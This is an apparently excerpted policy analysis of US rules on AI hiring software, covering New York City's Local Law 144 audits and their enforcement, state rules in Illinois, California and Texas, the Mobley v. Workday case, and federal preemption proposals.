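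Many states recognize disparate impact in their own discrimination laws, and some have moved to reinforce it, according to the National Law Review. If federal claims became harder to win and a federal ceiling displaced these state laws, including Illinois's HB 3773, some applicants could have no practical remedy for unintentional discrimination. But the state laws may also be vulnerable in court. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds states as well as the federal government, so an employer could use the office's constitutional argument against Illinois or California.

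### Finding out that an employer used a tool

A ban on discriminatory effects does little for applicants who never suspect discrimination. An applicant rejected by software may get the same form email as one rejected by a recruiter. Even applicants who know about the software see only their own result, and would need figures on hundreds of others to tell whether women or Black applicants fared worse. Even the EEOC would typically need to pursue a discrimination complaint to get this information, as Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance*.

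Civil rights advocates therefore want notices and published audits as well as a general ban. These disclosures would be even more valuable if courts required workers to identify the practice that harmed them when they first filed suit, as the Office of Legal Counsel proposes. New York City has required both notices and audits since July 2023, so its experience is the best available test of whether this information reaches applicants.

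### How many employers published an audit

In the fall of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

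Researchers found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

The students found no audit for the other 373 employers, but those employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but given its score too little weight for the law to apply, which employers judge for themselves. Some may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. The missing notices don't prove a violation either, because employers can email them to applicants and the students did not apply for jobs. Some employers may also have never heard of the law, or may have decided to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply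 but can't tell which of the rest are breaking the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. One employer had published an audit along with a long disclaimer saying that its software was not an AEDT.

Some evidence suggests that employers hid bad results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client to risk the fine. The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in the interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps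 most, score below that. If employers publish mainly their good results, the public audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

Job seekers got little from the audits that employers did post. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these documents.

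A later search found more audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, some posted by software vendors. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies were represented. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

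### The Comptroller's audit of DCWP

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors interviewed city staff, read DCWP's procedures, made test complaints and rechecked the agency's reviews of employers. They called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

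New Yorkers can complain about an employer through 311, the city's telephone line for public services. When the auditors called 311 with test complaints about hiring software, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The test calls suggest that the two complaints DCWP received about AEDTs are very weak evidence of how many employers complied.

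DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has ruled on whether these are actual violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

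DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because the agency had hardly looked. Its point about resources is more persuasive. DCWP had testified earlier that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this.

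The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to clarify how people can file complaints, train staff to handle them, track each one through to enforcement, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the agency has chosen to keep relying on complaints from applicants who may not know that an employer used the software.

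DCWP has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and became commissioner early in 2026. This does not appear to have led to any public penalty under Local Law 144 so far. The New York City Council has not strengthened the audit requirement either, though its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

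### What the published audits leave out

Even an employer that follows the law carefully may publish an audit that reveals little about its hiring. The most common problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex, so the auditor must leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several left out far more applicants than they included.

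For example, suppose that software advances 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women (108 of 400), so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the software rejected, it advanced 108 of 500 women, and the true ratio is 0.72. If all of them were women whom it advanced, women did better than men.

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, because it assigns all the missing applicants to a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. The lower figure is more realistic, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

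Pooling data can hide a problem at a single employer. A small company's software might advance 50 of 100 men but only 30 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.60. If the company pools its data with a larger one whose software advances 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the pooled ratio is 0.96, and both companies can publish it. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. They found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with many identical results, probably from the same underlying analyses. The city's rules allow this kind of sharing, but an applicant to JetBlue can learn little about the company's own hiring from such an audit.

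About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of the test data came from a random-number generator, and in another case every group had exactly the same selection rate. Audits based on such data can't show how the software treats people.

The law also leaves out some groups. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have detected this bias, because the required calculations do not cover age. Audits can also omit racial groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

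Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the rules let auditors decide what access to the software they need and how to interpret the evidence. Auditors may also exclude certain time periods from the data if the summary discloses it. Some auditors also got the arithmetic wrong or used their own definitions. The law requires them to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one that did.

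Still, 53 percent of the audits found a disparity, with at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and counts if just one is low. All the low ratios involved race, or race combined with sex. They don't prove discrimination, especially where a group is small, but few outsiders would have seen them without the law.

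### Whether to strengthen the law or give up on it

Supporters of regulation can point out that most of these failures have fairly obvious remedies. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, would require employers to register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. The agency would keep all the audits on a public website, so that nobody could quietly take down a bad one. Auditors would calculate how much the missing data could change the results and measure disparities at the cutoffs employers actually use. New York state legislators have proposed to cover tools that play a smaller part in a decision and to let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

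Illinois and California have avoided some of New York City's mistakes. Both cover software that only slightly influences a decision, and both give workers a way to bring a claim. But California does not require employers to disclose that they use the software, and Illinois still has no rules on what the notice it requires must contain. An applicant in either state may know less about a tool than a New York City applicant who finds the tool's audit.

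Opponents can argue that laws like New York's add cost without protection. An employer that complies pays for an audit every year and publishes figures that a rejected applicant's lawyer can use, while a competitor that decides the law doesn't apply to it avoids both. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether that helps or hurts applicants depends on whether the software was more or less biased than the recruiters who took over its work, and nobody has to audit the recruiters. Better audits would cost more. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

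The evidence better supports the complaint that the law protects applicants too little than the complaint that it costs employers too much. If only 18 of 391 employers posted an audit, the law probably hasn't cost most employers much beyond the fee for a lawyer's opinion that it doesn't apply to them. Applicants have plainly received less protection than the city council intended. But much of the trouble arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and the city then waits for complaints. A voluntary federal standard would leave even more to employers. SHRM's proposed safe harbor would give them less reason to fear a bad audit, which might lead more of them to test their software, but they could still keep the results from applicants.

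## Whether the rules conflict and what federal proposals would displace

Complaints about a patchwork of state laws often conflate rules that contradict each other with rules that only add requirements. If two states' rules contradicted each other, no employer could obey both, and only a change in the law would help. An employer facing added requirements can follow the strictest rule on each point, and the dispute is then about whether the protection justifies the expense.

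### One tool in four cities

A company with 500 employees might use the same software to rank résumés for office jobs in New York City, Chicago, Los Angeles and Dallas. Texas has its own law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and an unequal effect alone does not prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. The act also overrides local AI ordinances, so Dallas could not adopt a version of New York City's Local Law 144.

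| Duty | New York City | Chicago | Los Angeles | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score stands alone, counts most or overrules other criteria | Any use of AI in hiring | Any automated help with the decision | Any AI system |
| Notice | Ten business days before use | Yes, but contents undefined | None until January 2027 | None |
| Audit | Every year, with a public summary | None | None, but testing can help in court | None |
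| Records | Summary stays online until six months after last use | HB 3773 adds none | Four years | AI act adds none |
| Discrimination standard | Unequal effects, under the city's general law | Unequal effects | Unequal effects | Intent under the AI act, unequal effects under general employment law |

The company could avoid New York City's law by giving the score less weight, but Illinois and California laws would still cover the tool. The simplest course is to assume that every rule applies. Doing so would break no law, because none of the four places requires an employer to use such software or to weigh its score in a particular way.

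The company can post a notice that satisfies New York City on its national careers page, and Texas doesn't forbid telling applicants more than the law requires. Hiring in Chicago is harder to plan for because Illinois still has no rules on what its notice must contain. If the state eventually requires a separate document, the company will have to write two notices, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't mean the rules conflict.

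Only New York City requires an audit. That audit could help the company in Los Angeles, where a court may consider its testing. It could also hurt the company, because a rejected applicant in Chicago can read the published ratios. A company that tests privately can sometimes keep the results from the other side in a lawsuit. In a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data, Law360 reported in June 2026. Companies can't keep the ratios private for audits that New York City requires.

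California has the longest retention period, at four years, while federal rules generally require employers to keep hiring records for one year. A company that keeps everything for four years therefore meets the retention rules in all four places, at least for résumés.

The rules on video interviews come closer to contradicting each other. Illinois's 2020 law requires an employer to delete a recording within 30 days of an applicant's request, while California requires employers and their agents to keep an automated system's inputs for four years. Usually these rules cover different people. But a vendor in California might analyze an interview for a job in Chicago, and if California's rule applied to that work, the vendor might have to both keep the video and delete it. The problem is narrow and hypothetical, and either state could solve it with a short exception.

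### Whether Texas forbids what Illinois demands

Texas is the best test of the claim that the rules conflict, because its AI law covers only intentional discrimination, while the others also cover discriminatory effects. Suppose the software gives women an impact ratio of 0.75, and the company finds that the software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. If the gaps don't predict performance, the company can drop that criterion for everyone. This lowers its legal risk in Illinois and California, and it should not violate the Texas act because the change treats men and women alike.

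Federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex since 1991, so the company may not add points to women's scores in any of the four cities. In Texas, doing so would also be intentional discrimination.

The case is harder if the company sees the ranking and discards it because of who ranked highest. Under *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, an employer that discards results for racial reasons needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Changing the software before the next round of hiring is safer. A Texas attorney general who shared the Justice Department's dislike of disparate impact might argue that even this redesign was intentional discrimination. If Texas courts agreed, Texas would forbid a change that Illinois in effect requires. But that reading goes beyond the words of the act and fits badly with Texas's general employment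 law, which allows disparate impact claims. Even if the courts adopted it, the company could run one version of the software in Dallas and another in Chicago.

So one strict procedure would probably satisfy all four places. The company would commission a yearly audit, post the results and a detailed notice, wait ten business days, keep its data for four years and remove criteria that screen out a group without measuring anything the job requires. Employers could still object to the expense and the uncertainty, especially over remote jobs. If a remote job belongs to the New York office but attracts applicants from all four cities, the company has to work out which rules protect which applicants.

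### Rules that take effect in 2027

The procedure will also need revision. Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act takes effect in January 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new version mainly requires notice, so a company that adds Denver to its list will have to write another notice but won't need to commission an audit like New York City's. Connecticut has also passed an AI law, SB 5, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the state among the technology industry's recent defeats.

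California's privacy agency has written rules separate from the Civil Rights Council's. From January 2027, businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, mostly larger ones, must notify applicants before using software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in hiring. Applicants can ask how the software reached its result. They can also opt out, unless the business uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without discriminating unlawfully. These rules do not apply to a company whose recruiters understand the software's rankings, review them properly and have authority to depart from them, but the Civil Rights Council's rules still do.

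California has also passed SB 947, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It covers discipline and firing but not hiring, so it does not affect the résumé-ranking tool. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required notice to applicants as well as workers, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*.

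*SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers, from July 2027, to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate its output with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the software. The worker can then ask for a description of the data behind the decision. The penalty is $500 per violation. A union contract can waive the law if it protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

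SB 947 also forbids employers to use an automated system to infer a worker's protected status. This should not obstruct New York City's audits, which need data on race and sex, because the city already forbids auditors to guess those details.

California's legislature tried to limit duplication by exempting employers that give SB 947's notice from "substantially similar" notice provisions in other California laws. But the exemption doesn't cover the privacy agency's rules, so a large California employer may have to follow two sets of notice rules when it fires someone. California also can't excuse anyone from Illinois's rules. And SB 947 lets cities give workers equal or greater protection, whereas Texas forbids its cities to add anything. Employers' objection that the rules keep multiplying is therefore fair, even within a single state.

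### Mobley v. Workday

So far the company has been able to assume that the law of the place where it hires applies, but a June 2026 ruling in Derek Mobley's lawsuit weakened that assumption. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software, and every one rejected him. HR Dive reports that many of the rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Three other applicants later joined him and added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act.

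Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's law should not cover applicants who live elsewhere, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants alleged that Workday designed, maintained and controlled its tools, and did the screening, from its California headquarters. If so, Lin reasoned, California would be regulating conduct within its own borders, wherever the applicants lived. She also relied on the *Raines* decision to hold that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable.

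Suppose the company in the example buys its software from a California vendor. A rejected applicant in Dallas could now try to sue the vendor under California law, even though that law may not apply to the company. The vendor would have good reason to design the software to California's standard everywhere and pass on the cost. The Chamber argues that a national company ends up following the strictest state's rules, and the ruling provides an example. Texas legislators chose an intent standard for AI, but a California vendor may still have to consider whether its software has discriminatory effects on Texas applicants.

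However, Judge Lin decided only that the applicants had alleged enough to continue, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated. Workday calls the claims false and told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". ASE, an employers' association, thinks the ruling's reasoning may be a stretch and that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, could overturn it. That may take a while. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal early on a different question, whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

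The Chamber's proposed pause on AI rules would leave the applicants' California claims in place. Those claims rest on the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, a general discrimination law that applies to human recruiters as much as to software, and the pause would exempt such laws.

### What Congress has refused to pass

Congress has come closest to displacing the hiring rules with a proposed ten-year moratorium in 2025. The House version would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Local Law 144, which deals almost entirely with such systems, would have been clearly vulnerable, as would HB 3773's provisions on AI. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

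The margin exaggerates the opposition. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat to how the drafters fitted the ban to the Senate's budget rules, rather than to near-unanimous opposition to the idea. By the time of the vote, the Senate had turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Republican leaders tried again in December 2025 to pass preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final text.

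Proposals like the moratorium usually exempt "generally applicable" laws. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, finds that experts agree very little on what the phrase means, beyond that such a law does not single out AI. New York City's law plainly singles out AI. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI is part of a general civil rights act but applies only to AI, so it would probably be displaced too, leaving the rest of the act in place. The outcome for California is the hardest to predict, because its rules on automated systems interpret a statute that covers every method of hiring. A court might strike down the requirement to keep automated-system data for four years and still let an applicant sue under the statute over the same software.

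### What the president can do alone

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after the defense bill effort failed. The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Until it does, employers have to comply with the state law.

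The Justice Department intervened in *xAI v. Weiser*, a suit by Elon Musk's AI company against Colorado's attorney general over the state's 2024 act. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent that the department could use against Illinois or New York City. The suit may have led Colorado to act sooner, though the state had already postponed the act once.

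Even without a court ruling, the threat of losing broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). This happened even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to name the laws it considers onerous. Employers must still follow existing rules, but they may face fewer new ones.

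The order also called for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law displaces state laws that make AI systems alter truthful output. In July the agency proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and it would not bind courts even if adopted. The FTC's argument would be hard to apply to New York City's law, which requires no change to a tool whatever the audit finds. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects is more vulnerable, because an employer may have to change a tool's rankings to comply.

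In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also recommended that states not unduly burden lawful uses of AI. Ranking résumés is a lawful use, so a statute with that wording could limit state hiring rules. Employers would then face years of uncertainty while courts decided whether an annual audit is an undue burden.

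### What the bills in Congress would reach

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

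The hiring rules in New York City, Illinois and California mostly regulate how employers use software rather than how it is built, so they would survive the federal draft. A *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) document from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that states could still regulate the use of AI and enforce general civil rights and workplace laws. The state laws it lists as displaced concern training data, watermarks and the safety of the most powerful models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advises companies that their state duties on employment would largely remain. The draft would also have required employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor.

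The draft left room for an employer that builds its own software to challenge Local Law 144 in court, though New York City seems to have the better argument. The city requires an audit before an employer first uses a tool, and the employer could argue that this regulates a developer's acts before deployment. The city would answer that it regulates the use, since a company can build any tool without an audit as long as it never uses the tool on candidates.

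*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the line between development and use does not hold in practice. An employer can't retrain a vendor's model, and the evidence of why a model treats groups differently may exist only in the vendor's records. ARI is right that the draft would have stopped a state from requiring vendors to test ranking models for bias before selling them. But it goes too far in suggesting that only its developer can fix a biased tool. An employer can often change a cutoff, switch off a criterion or stop using the tool, and it has a reason to do so if it is liable for the results.

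The sponsors narrowed the clause in July, when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill defines developers broadly enough to include a company that builds a résumé ranker for its own use. But its disclosure and audit provisions concern catastrophic risks, which the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident reports concern events such as stolen models and loss of control. A bias audit of hiring software falls outside all three categories, so the employer that builds its own tool would lose its argument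 against Local Law 144.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork.

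Employers who want a ceiling on hiring rules are therefore less likely to get one from the new Congress than from the one that rejected the moratorium. President Trump can veto a bill that protects stronger state laws, but a veto would also leave those laws in force. Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act contains a federal standard for hiring software, so if either became law, the company in the four-city example would still need New York City's audit, Illinois's notice and California's records.
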